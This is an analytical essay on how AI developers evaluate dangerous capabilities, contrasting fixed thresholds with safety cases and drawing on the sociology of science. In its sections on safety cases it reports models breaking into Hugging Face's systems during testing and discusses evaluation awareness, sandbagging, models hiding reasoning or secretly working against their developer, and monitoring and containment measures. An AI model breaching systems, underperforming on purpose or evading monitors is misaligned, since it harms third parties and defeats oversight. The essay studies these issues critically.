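People would still have to judge what the results of even this trial meant. Righetti asked whether a success rate of 5% would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. OpenAI had said that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. In a later piece, Righetti concluded that the company's test results did not clearly establish this.

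### When models start to pass

Inability arguments stop working once a model can do the dangerous task. Buck Shlegeris, who researches evaluations, predicted that they would "fail over the next year", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. A developer that still wants to release such a model needs a different argument, and Clymer and colleagues describe three.

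In a control argument, developers accept that the model could cause harm on its own but claim that monitoring, restricted access and other measures prevent it. The premises are nearly the same as in an inability argument, except that the red team attacks the model and its safeguards together. In a trustworthiness argument, developers accept that the model could cause harm even with those measures in place but claim that it reliably won't. In a deference argument, they rely on the advice of other AI systems that people have found at least as credible as human experts. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in order as models became more powerful.

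Different safety arguments need different tests. A capability score can support an inability argument, but a trustworthiness argument needs evidence of how the model behaves, including in situations that nobody tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the company's evaluations "proxies" because OpenAI cannot put a model in every situation it might meet. One complication is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that tended to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests could help rank models. But the scores were a poor estimate of how often a model would misbehave, and a safety case with a 0.1% limit needs that estimate.

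### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy allowed for such arguments before 2026. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. In October 2025, the company published a trial version of such a case. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. Holden Karnofsky, who had set out the case for if-then commitments the year before, was one of the four authors. Anthropic published the assessment with an internal review and a review by METR.

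Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires regular risk reports. According to Anthropic's page on the policy, this version took effect on 24 February 2026 and is a comprehensive rewrite around these reports and published safety plans. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

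The first report under the new policy appeared the same month. In it, Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk across several categories. Much of the supporting material described the safeguards Anthropic used to monitor employees' use of its models, review changes to its code, and protect the models from theft. METR reviewed the argument about automated research using some evidence the public did not have, including five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

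The second report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the argument about misalignment has a formal structure, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report. The report rates the overall risk from each danger in words, and the ratings depend on quite different evidence.

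Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change was therefore based on how models had behaved, which a rule based only on capability scores would not have taken into account.

The argument about automated research is closer to an inability argument. The rating stayed at "low", but Anthropic held it with less confidence because models had come close to the maximum on its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When a model nearly maxes out a test, the test can't measure how much more the model can do. Anthropic also relied on an estimate of how much AI had sped up its own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority"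 of the code Anthropic added to its products and that research was significantly faster as a result, but that the company did not believe it was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This estimate is more relevant than a test score because it concerns the actual speed of research, but it is harder to make because nobody can observe how fast the same staff would have worked without the model.

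To guard its more capable models against biological weapons misuse, Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on some 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report came out during that period. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, and in August it retroactively revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, as ai.rud.is recounts.

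The model's test scores could have been accurate throughout those eleven months. A control argument can fail because one of its claims about the company's own operations is false, and no capability test would reveal that. The episode is also a reason to write the argument down, since a reader of the August report could see which claim had failed and which rating it affected.

### OpenAI's safety cases

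OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during testing in July 2026. In its September training guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

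The guidelines ask for evidence about the model, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. They also ask staff to write down dissenting views before a run and to describe the remaining risks. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that full compliance would be far better than existing practice but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and was uneasy about arguments that proceed by listing risks. He also thought an attempt at misconduct should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

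By November, OpenAI was applying the approach beyond training, with different protections at each stage between its safety reviews. During research, when staff know least about how the model behaves, the argument depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI said it trained its most advanced models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees and customers use the model for real work, it needs wider access, so more of the argument has to depend on the model's conduct and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the argument starts with control and adds trustworthiness as access widens.

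Some of the individual claims are now public. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, agreed in November to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Mowshowitz lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. If the last claim is false, the second and third lose much of their support, because a model that can hide its reasoning may also be able to hide an attempt. A rule with a separate trigger for each test cannot account for this dependence.

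### Why companies moved away from fixed triggers

The argument for these changes is that fixed triggers worked best while models were clearly below them. A low score settled the matter with little work, and nobody had to say much about safeguards. Once models reach the top of the available tests, a company can no longer use those tests to rule out the dangerous ability or measure it. It could cautiously treat every such model as dangerous, but the rule would then give the same result for each new model, however much the models differ.

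Triggers also give little guidance on what to do after a model crosses them. A company whose last three models were above a threshold still has to decide whether the fourth is safe to release, which depends on its safeguards, its users and how earlier models behaved. Much of the framework that OpenAI is rewriting also dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

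Competition gives a separate reason, similar to the one behind OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, and it applies most directly to Anthropic's pledge. A company that pauses alone may lose customers without preventing harm, while a company with a large lead loses less by pausing and its pause has more effect. But this reasoning is about what a pause would achieve and does not show that the model is safe. A developer could conclude that its safeguards were inadequate and continue anyway, so a decision to continue under the new policy is weaker evidence of the model's safety than it would have been under the old one.

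### The room that judgement leaves

Critics worry that a company free to weigh all the evidence will usually find that it supports a release. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly number of successful attacks by multiplying three numbers: 100 attempts, a 2% chance that the model's help is decisive, and a 0.5% chance that the safeguards fail. The result is 0.01 successful attacks a year. If the limit is 0.005, the release should not go ahead. But nobody knows any of these numbers to within a factor of three, and cutting any one of them to a third brings the estimate under the limit, to about 0.0033. Staff could do this without lying, by looking harder for mistakes in the assumptions that stand in the way of a launch.

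Anthropic's ratings are open to the same worry. Axios reported that after Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, it did not slow development broadly, although it did not plan to release one particularly capable internal model. That may have been the right response to a risk that was still "low". But bad judgment is harder to detect than a broken rule, and readers who think the rating should have had larger consequences have no agreed standard by which to argue that.

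Defenders can reply that judgement was always involved, since OpenAI's advisory group did not have to follow the indicative scores. A written argument at least shows readers the assumptions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz said he had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot, some of it alarming. This openness is an advantage over a bare finding that a model is below a threshold, but it depends on the company's willingness to publish evidence against itself.

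Clymer and colleagues proposed stricter constraints on safety cases than companies have adopted. The developer would write the safety case, but someone else, such as a regulator or an industry committee, would assess it. They also recommend that assessors read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that auditors be able to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines a premise. Under these rules, when classifiers were found to have been off for eleven months, auditors could have suspended an approval in addition to the change in rating.

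In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, including that they have considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid and that elicitation is adequate. Outside experts would judge whether the developers had justified each one. If they had not, development would stop by default, even if no test had found a dangerous ability. At present, a company that rates a risk "low" with less confidence than before can usually carry on, but under this rule too little confidence would itself be grounds to halt. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would probably halt much of the industry's most advanced work.

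OpenAI's training guidelines offer a more modest compromise, recommending that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set specific levels at which this blocks further progress. These fixed limits protect the evidence that the rest of the argument depends on, while people still judge the argument itself.

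## The view from sociology of science: a result depends on agreement about the test

Triggers and safety cases both depend on people being able to recognise a good test. A company that fixes a score in advance assumes that the test will measure the right ability, and a company that writes a safety case has to show that its testers drew that ability out. Sociologists of science have studied how people decide whether a test is good when nobody yet knows the right answer. They argue that a result becomes an accepted fact only when the relevant people agree that the test was proper, and that the result alone cannot produce this agreement.

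### Weber's gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent events in space send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar. A passing wave would make the bar vibrate, and crystals would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Weber isolated the bar from outside disturbances and compared readings from bars in different places. In 1969 he claimed about seven detections a day. Other physicists thought this was far too many, because the universe would soon burn itself up if it produced that much radiation. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing.

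The sociologist Harry Collins drove across the United States in 1972 and 1975 to ask physicists what they believed about Weber's claim and why. He found that the six failures had not settled the matter. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's notes on Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985).

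Collins named this problem the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But a good detector is one that gives the right answer, and the right answer depends on whether the waves are there, which is what physicists needed the detector to find out. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, traces the problem to experimenting being a skill, much of which is know-how that nobody can fully write down. Usually the only reliable way to check whether someone has done an experiment properly is to look at the result, and people can't use that check if they disagree about what the result should be.

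The regress does not arise everywhere. Collins also studied physicists trying to build a new kind of laser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* recounts that they had great trouble getting it to work but never disagreed about whether it was working, because a working laser could vaporise concrete.

Without such a sign, the physicists judging Weber and his critics used other evidence. They told Collins they considered whether they had worked with the experimenter before, the size and prestige of the experimenter's university, and even the experimenter's nationality. Collins concluded that no set of purely scientific criteria could have decided the matter. Feiten questions this inference, since scientists may use gossip and reputation even when better criteria are available.

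Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 almost nobody believed Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, though Weber never changed his mind. Most of the physicists who found nothing had been hesitant in print, because their result could mean either that there were no waves or that they lacked the skill to find them. Then Richard Garwin rejected Weber's claim without hedging, and others followed. In Collins' account, these forthright readings of ambiguous results ended the dispute. A member of one critical group told him that an ordinary paper reporting a failure to find waves "would have just sunk without trace".

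### The regress in a failed capability test

Collins developed his argument for physics, so extending it to dangerous-capability evaluations is an inference. But someone testing an AI model is in much the same position as the hesitant physicists he described. Barnett and Thiergart argued that a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the elicitation was poor. To tell which, testers would need to know independently whether the model has the ability, and then they would not need the test. Elicitation is also a skill, and testers have no complete list of the prompts and tools that would count as doing it properly.

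Collins' work helps explain what people do after a failed test, which is to judge the test partly by what they already believe about the model. A simple calculation shows that they can do so without being unreasonable. Let *a* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and *e* the probability that the elicitation is good enough to reveal it. Assume that these are independent, that good elicitation always reveals the ability, and that a model without it always fails. After a failure:

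- the probability that the model has the ability is *a*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *ae*);
- the probability that the elicitation was good is *e*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ae*).

Suppose two readers of a system card both think there is a 50% chance that the elicitation was good. The first is 90% sure that the model can hack into company networks. After learning that the model failed the test, she is still 82% sure, but she now gives the elicitation only a 9% chance of having been good. The second starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. After the same result, he lowers that to 5% and gives the elicitation a 47% chance of having been good. Both have updated correctly, but they now disagree about the test as well as the model, and they cannot settle the disagreement about the test without settling the one about the model.

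A successful hack is more like the laser, because there is a clear sign that it worked. If a model retrieves hidden text that it could have reached only by breaking into a machine, few people will deny that it broke in, though they may still disagree about whether it could break into a well-defended company. Even a high score in biology gives no such sign, because testers stop well short of letting anyone make a weapon and have to rely on experts' opinions of written plans. The regress therefore causes the most trouble when a developer wants to rule an ability out.

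### Franklin's objection and Collins' answer

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, thinks physicists had good scientific reasons to reject Weber's results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, describes the critics' checks. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs. Weber had suggested that the waves came in longer pulses than expected, which his method of analysis was better at detecting, so the critics applied his method to their data and still found nothing. They also sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, which neither they nor Weber could do with Weber's method.

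Weber's work also had faults. He admitted to a programming error that had produced false matches between two of his detectors, and he reported matches between two sets of data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Franklin concedes that the physicists followed no formal rule, such as rejecting anyone who made four mistakes, but considers their judgement reasonable.

Franklin's main answer to the regress is calibration, which means checking an instrument on something already known. A physicist with a new spectrometer, which splits light into its component wavelengths, can point it at hydrogen, whose pattern is already known. If the spectrometer reproduces that pattern, she has a reason to trust it on an unknown substance. According to Perovic's summary of the dispute in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017),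 Franklin holds that physicists can validate how they produce a result independently of how they interpret it, while Collins holds that calibration alone cannot validate a result.

Collins replies that calibration works only if people agree that the known signal is a fair substitute for the unknown one. Weber's critics used electrical pulses as the known signal. One physicist objected that such a pulse acts on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. He tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar instead. Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the electrical pulses as a substitute. He adds that he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that nobody can repeat an experiment.

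AI developers could calibrate their elicitation too, by training a model to hide a known ability and giving it to testers who don't know what to look for. Physicists have held similar rehearsals, in which organisers secretly put fake signals into later gravitational-wave detectors to see how the scientists would handle them.

Suppose testers recover the hidden ability 95% of the time. If the first reader accepts this as a measure of the elicitation, *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and after a failed test she would be 31% sure that the model can hack into company networks, down from 82%. But she might object that an ability someone has deliberately hidden is easier to recover than one that nobody has yet learned to use. If she gives this objection a 50% chance of being right, and would return to an *e* of 0.5 if it is, her average *e* is 0.725 and she would be 71% sure. Calibration gives her a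 good reason to change her mind, but how far she does so depends on whether she accepts the deliberately hidden ability as a substitute for one that nobody has yet learned to use.

Independent methods can help where calibration is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of biologists who see the same dots in a cell through several kinds of microscope. Instruments that work so differently are very unlikely to all produce the same false pattern. A developer could combine methods in the same way, using automated attacks, tests by outside specialists with their own harnesses, and an uplift study. If each method had a 30% chance of missing a real ability, and the misses were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time.

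The figure would be much higher if the methods shared a weakness. A model that deliberately underperforms may do so in all three, and all three teams may lack a prompting technique that someone discovers a year later. Reading the model's attempts can help testers identify why it failed. For example, if it found the flaw in a system but ran out of time, they can give it more time and see whether it succeeds.

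Franklin's argument about Weber is persuasive, because Weber's results had faults that even a supporter could have recognised. But Franklin considers the episode untypical, because physicists can usually agree on a calibration signal. Tests of a model's hacking ability are closer to the usual case, since people have carried out many real attacks and know what success looks like. Tests of whether a model can help with an unprecedented biological weapon are closer to Weber's case, because there is no safe, agreed example to check the method against.

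### Missiles that never flew the real route

Calibration raises the more general question of whether a test resembles real use. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, examined this question in a 1989 article and in his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The United States tested its long-range nuclear missiles by firing them from California to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. In a war they would have flown north towards the Soviet Union. Critics argued that small differences in gravity along the northern route could push the missiles off target by an amount that no Pacific test would reveal. They also pointed out that crews moved the missiles to a test base and fitted them with measuring equipment before launch. Defenders replied that they understood the Earth's gravity well enough to correct for the different route.

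Both sides could agree about where every missile had landed, but they disagreed about whether a flight to the Marshall Islands was enough like a flight to the Soviet Union. More test flights over the Pacific could not have ended that argument. Trevor Pinch, who worked with Collins on the sociology of science, generalised the point in 1993. Engineers use a test to predict or explain how a technology behaves in use, and to do that they have to judge the test similar to actual use. Any two situations differ in countless ways, so a critic can always find a difference, and people have to decide which differences matter.

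*Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) quotes MacKenzie's observation that people accept most test results routinely. He thought logic and reality were not enough to explain this, and that conventions shared by accredited specialists also played a part. People notice those conventions mainly when someone with a reason to challenge them does so. Uncertainty about missile accuracy gave several groups such a reason, and according to *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006), they used it to argue for keeping crewed bombers, cancelling the MX missile, and building larger warheads.

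The same kinds of dispute arise over a capture-the-flag score. Someone who wants to release the model can argue that a real attack would be harder, because the puzzle has a known solution and no defenders are watching. An opponent who wants a delay can reply that a real attack might be easier, since a criminal would have weeks to work and could take over whenever the model got stuck. Both differences are real, and repeating the puzzles would not show which matters more. Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* draws on this tradition to argue that every test of an AI product reflects a partial view of what it can do.

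Developers can narrow the dispute by making the test more like the use they are worried about, for instance by adding active defenders to a simulated network. They can also say before testing which differences between the test and that use they consider important. The reasons for deciding early how the company will respond to a result also apply to agreeing early on the test, although the people who agree may all work for the company.

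MacKenzie also found that doubt varied with people's distance from the work. The engineers closest to missile guidance knew its weaknesses, and opponents of the programme were ready to believe the worst. People in between, who managed the programme or relied on its results, tended to be the most confident. Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* includes a related remark by Collins about science, that "distance lends enchantment". If AI companies follow the same pattern, an executive who reads a one-line finding that a model is below a threshold will trust it more than the engineers who struggled with the test harness do. Some of the engineers' doubts would need to reach the person who makes the release decision.

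### Why some tests are still better than others

Neither Collins nor MacKenzie holds that people may believe whatever they like about a test, though their arguments can sound that way. In *What's wrong with relativism?*, Collins (1998) denies that the sociology of science portrays science as flawed or shoddy. In *Changing Order* he wrote that "neither anarchy nor nihilism" follows from his account, and that scientists are still the experts to consult about the natural world. MacKenzie accepted that people cannot shape the material world at will.

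Collins' reaction to the discovery of gravitational waves illustrates the difference between believing a result and explaining why scientists accept it. When much more sensitive detectors recorded a signal on 14 September 2015, he first assumed it was another false alarm, but within days he had decided it was "the real thing". As a sociologist, he still wanted to explain why physicists believed this signal after rejecting about half a dozen earlier ones. He does not let himself answer "because it was true", since the people deciding at the time had only the evidence to judge by. This rule, which Collins calls methodological relativism, is for studying how scientists reach agreement and leaves open whether they are right.

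A model either can or cannot carry out a given attack under given conditions, whatever a committee agrees about it. Some tests give much better evidence of this than others. A test is poor if its answers appeared in the training data or if it cut the model off halfway through the task. Fixing these problems improves the test, and people who disagree about the model can usually recognise that.

Collins' claim is mainly about the short term, when determined critics can keep a dispute open. By his reckoning in 1998, that short term had lasted about half a century for experiments on the constancy of the speed of light, and 30 years so far for gravitational waves. A company that releases several models a year has to act while competent people still disagree, and later evidence may come from the harm it was trying to prevent.

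### Tests that change the people around them

Collins, Pinch and MacKenzie looked for social influences on how people carry out and interpret tests. The sociologists Noortje Marres and David Stark instead ask what tests do to society. They propose studying a test's consequences, including the further tests it leads to, as well as the question it settles. They also argue that earlier sociologists, who tried to explain why people trust technical tests, took public trust in experts for granted, and that this trust is no longer secure.

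*Put to the test* discusses Marres's study of trials of self-driving and other "intelligent" vehicles on public roads in London, Coventry and Milton Keynes. The engineers wanted to evaluate how vehicles and road users behaved. But a trial on an open road involves everyone else who uses it, and according to the paper, Marres argues that such trials can also test society. In the same collection, Coombs studies the stress tests that financial supervisors run on banks. Nobody can yet check these tests against a future crisis, so Coombs suggests judging them by whether they let supervisors take action that they could not otherwise have taken.

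Dangerous-capability evaluations can change their surroundings too. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity restricted who could use its more advanced abilities, which changed the risk from the model. Publishing a score can also encourage rivals to train their models on similar tasks, which makes the test less informative next time. The effect was more direct when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that was not involved in their evaluation.

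Coombs' standard is useful for tests that nobody can check against a catastrophe. A biology test that prompts a company to build safeguards six months early may be worth running even if its score is only a rough guide to the danger. But the company still would not know whether the score was right. A misleading test can also have large consequences, such as reassuring a company that should have delayed a release. Marres and Stark deliberately define tests broadly enough to include jam sessions and first dates, so their approach is better for tracing a test's effects than for choosing between two tests of the same ability.

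### Why officials under suspicion prefer numbers

Companies and regulators put a lot of effort into finding a numerical threshold, even if judgement is unavoidable. The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials turn to strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. A number calculated by a public rule looks less like a personal choice, and an official who followed the rule is easier to defend.

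One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed the federal government to take part in flood-control projects only if the benefits exceeded the costs. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps' estimates, it responded by making its methods more uniform and detailed. Porter contrasts the Corps with nineteenth-century British actuaries, who estimated insurance companies' risks. The actuaries told Parliament that insurance depended on the judgement of experienced men and that fixed rules would do harm. They were trusted enough to keep much of their discretion.

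On this account, people want numbers in AI safety partly because they distrust the companies. Readers can check whether a model improved plans by the ten percentage points that Gupta and colleagues required, but they have to take a company's word that the model's help was not "meaningful". OpenAI's suggestion to use perplexity as a measure for industry-wide limits has a similar appeal.

The Corps' rules made it harder to justify a dam simply because a powerful politician wanted one, and Porter's argument does not imply that the numbers are wrong or that expert judgement would be better. But a measure that outsiders can check easily may leave out what specialists know. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, that could include a tester's impression that the model came close to succeeding, or that it would have succeeded with one more tool.

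### Science made for a decision

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the use of science in law and government, described a related problem in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientists who advise American regulators. She distinguished research science from regulatory science, which is done to support a decision. Researchers can usually leave a question open until they have better evidence, but regulators have deadlines. Regulators also often depend on studies paid for by the industry they regulate, and they expect lawyers and interest groups to attack whatever they conclude.

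Her cases include Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban it because animal studies suggested it could cause cancer. The agency's panel of outside scientists found the studies too weak, so the agency dropped the proposal and required new studies. In 1989, before those were finished, it decided their early results were worrying enough to move towards a ban again, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food.

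The panel had been asked a scientific question, but its answer depended partly on a policy choice. A study may be too weak to prove that a chemical causes cancer and still be strong enough to justify keeping it off apples. How strong it has to be depends on whether people would rather risk banning a safe chemical or allowing a harmful one. Jasanoff found that scientists and officials negotiated the line between science and policy as they went along. Whether a question was described as science or policy affected whether the advisers or the officials had more authority over it. She did not think regulators could avoid this by completely separating science from policy. Advice worked best when the process let both sides negotiate and still produced conclusions that scientists would accept.

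In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) applies the idea of regulatory science to AI companies' safety frameworks and argues that their authority depends on a visibly proper procedure. The resemblance is close, because developers test a model to decide whether to release it, usually with a launch approaching, and the company that wants to sell the model produces most of the evidence. One difference is that the agency's advisers on Alar came from outside the agency, while OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group.

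OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold, despite scoring 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, mixes science and policy in the way Jasanoff described. The score is a measurement, and experienced testers are well placed to say how the challenges compare with a real network. But somebody also had to decide how sure OpenAI should be that the model was below the threshold before releasing it without the safeguards for a High rating. The answer depends on how much risk to other people is acceptable, and skill in testing models does not qualify anyone to settle that for them. If OpenAI presents the whole finding as technical, outsiders may not notice that it has made this choice.

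## The view that companies' control of testing shapes what counts as a capability

If a result becomes a fact only when people agree that the test was proper, it matters who designs the test and whose agreement counts. AI developers usually design the dangerous-capability evaluations of their own models. Their staff describe the threat, choose the tasks, run the model and decide how much to publish. Some critics argue that this control biases the scores and also influences which abilities people name, measure and worry about.

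### How companies use scores to persuade

Grill, of the University of Michigan, calls capabilities "contested constructions". People outside a company come to believe that a model can do something from scores, demonstrations and news reports. Much of that material comes from people who want the model to succeed, and others dispute it. In December 2023, for example, Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model scored 90% for "general" capability, against 86.4% for OpenAI's rival model. The figures came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A reader who saw only the "general" label would not know that someone had chosen exam questions to represent general ability.

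Companies have a lot of money at stake in these demonstrations. Grill recalls that an error in a demonstration of Google's Bard chatbot cut the company's value by about $100 billion in a day. Outsiders who cannot check a claim have to decide whom to trust, as they did when Microsoft researchers announced that they had seen an early form of artificial general intelligence but did not release the data needed to verify it.

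The choice of measure can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Grill cites research that traced several supposedly sudden jumps in ability to the scoring rule and the size of the test. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model's reliability on each step rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and then 95% over four versions. The share of completed attacks then rises from about 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. A company could report completed attacks to announce a breakthrough, or reliability per step to describe steady progress.

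Grill also calls capabilities "situated accomplishments", meaning that an ability comes from a person, a prompt and a setting as well as from the model. One ChatGPT user identified an illness that doctors had missed, but someone with other symptoms and another prompt might get worthless advice. People who test for dangerous capabilities largely accept this. They work on harnesses because tools change what a model can do, and they run uplift studies because a model helps some people more than others. Grill's point poses more of a challenge to short statements in system cards that a model has or lacks an ability, because they leave out who was using the model and how.

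According to Grill, the tests also depend on academics and hobbyists, who write benchmarks and compete on public leaderboards, mostly without pay from the companies that benefit. Low-paid contractors rate answers and look for harmful ones, and ordinary users supply prompts and complaints. A company can use all of this to improve its next model. Researchers participate partly because testing is one of the few ways they can work with the strongest models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the developers. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the scholars Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

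The complaint about unpaid labour applies less to dangerous-capability evaluations, because company staff, specialist firms and recruited experts do much of the work. The more serious problem for these evaluations is dependence on the company, since outside testers need its permission to see an unreleased model. Contracts can restrict testing even after a product is on sale. Ho, a law professor, describes a start-up whose licence for an AI platform barred a law school from any "test or review" of the platform.

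### Tests that stand in for standards

Control over tests matters more when governments rely on the results. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and officials treat AI evaluations as if they were formal standards, like those for medical devices or food safety. They take three features of a standard from a definition by NIST, the American standards agency: it is technical, people reach it by consensus, and that consensus relies on experts in the relevant field, often working through a recognised standards body.

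In most industries, people agree on a standard and testers then check products against it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the tests came first and are now used in place of a standard. In June 2025, for example, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations at the centre of its work. Because nobody has agreed which test suits which purpose, a company can choose tests that suit its interests.

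OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are clearly technical. A capture-the-flag challenge has a right answer, and another team with the same software and access could repeat it. The threshold is less clearly technical because it refers to "reasonably hardened" targets.

The tests have little consensus behind them. The International Organization for Standardization, which Abdu and Jacobs use for comparison, has formal votes, rules on balanced representation and procedures for dealing with objections. At OpenAI, staff write the threat models and a group appointed by the company's leadership approves them. Developers agree to some extent, and their safety frameworks have many elements in common, but this agreement resembles a practice that Abdu and Jacobs trace to the 1980s, when small consortia of private firms began writing standards faster by leaving out other interested parties. The Frontier Model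 Forum, which four developers founded, similarly leaves out other interested parties.

Expertise is the strongest basis for the authority of dangerous-capability evaluations. Abdu and Jacobs object that companies present AI engineers as authorities on subjects such as child safety, elections and bias. That criticism is weaker for hacking, where the engineers may be security specialists, and for biology, where developers bring in outside scientists. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, set their cut-offs with specialists. But the company still picks the experts, and no recognised body endorses their judgement. The evaluations also lack consensus, which gives a voluntary standard most of its authority over people who did not write it.

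Abdu and Jacobs sometimes read the industry's motives uncharitably. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that testing was much less developed for AI than for cars and aircraft, and urged funding for better measurement. Abdu and Jacobs treat his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation. But his stated reason was to make sure that a system of testing and auditing would work, and a supporter of regulation could give the same reason.

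Abdu and Jacobs propose agreeing on standards before writing evaluations, with the public interest represented in both. For biological weapons, a public body might first decide how large an increase in a novice's chance of success is unacceptable, and scientists would then design a study able to detect an increase of that size. This would take time, and companies release new models every few months. The public could not safely see every detail of a biology test, but it could debate the acceptable increase without seeing the questions. Abdu and Jacobs do not claim that standards would remove the politics. Large firms have used complicated standards to keep competitors out and have paid for the research that committees relied on.

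### Who decides how much danger is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply a similar criticism to judgements of danger. They argue that, because no public risk threshold exists for AI, companies and AI safety organisations have taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable. They say these groups have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, which makes it easier to adopt AI for military use with weaker protections.

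Khlaaf and Myers West also regard warnings about human extinction as speculative, which many supporters of dangerous-capability evaluations would dispute. Their argument about who should set the limit does not depend on this view, because someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility has at least as much reason to want people other than the developer to set it.

Safety organisations often share the developers' assumptions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and the study of threats to humanity's existence. The paper examines how the community maintains itself through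 web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so decision-makers hear the same ideas from several sources.

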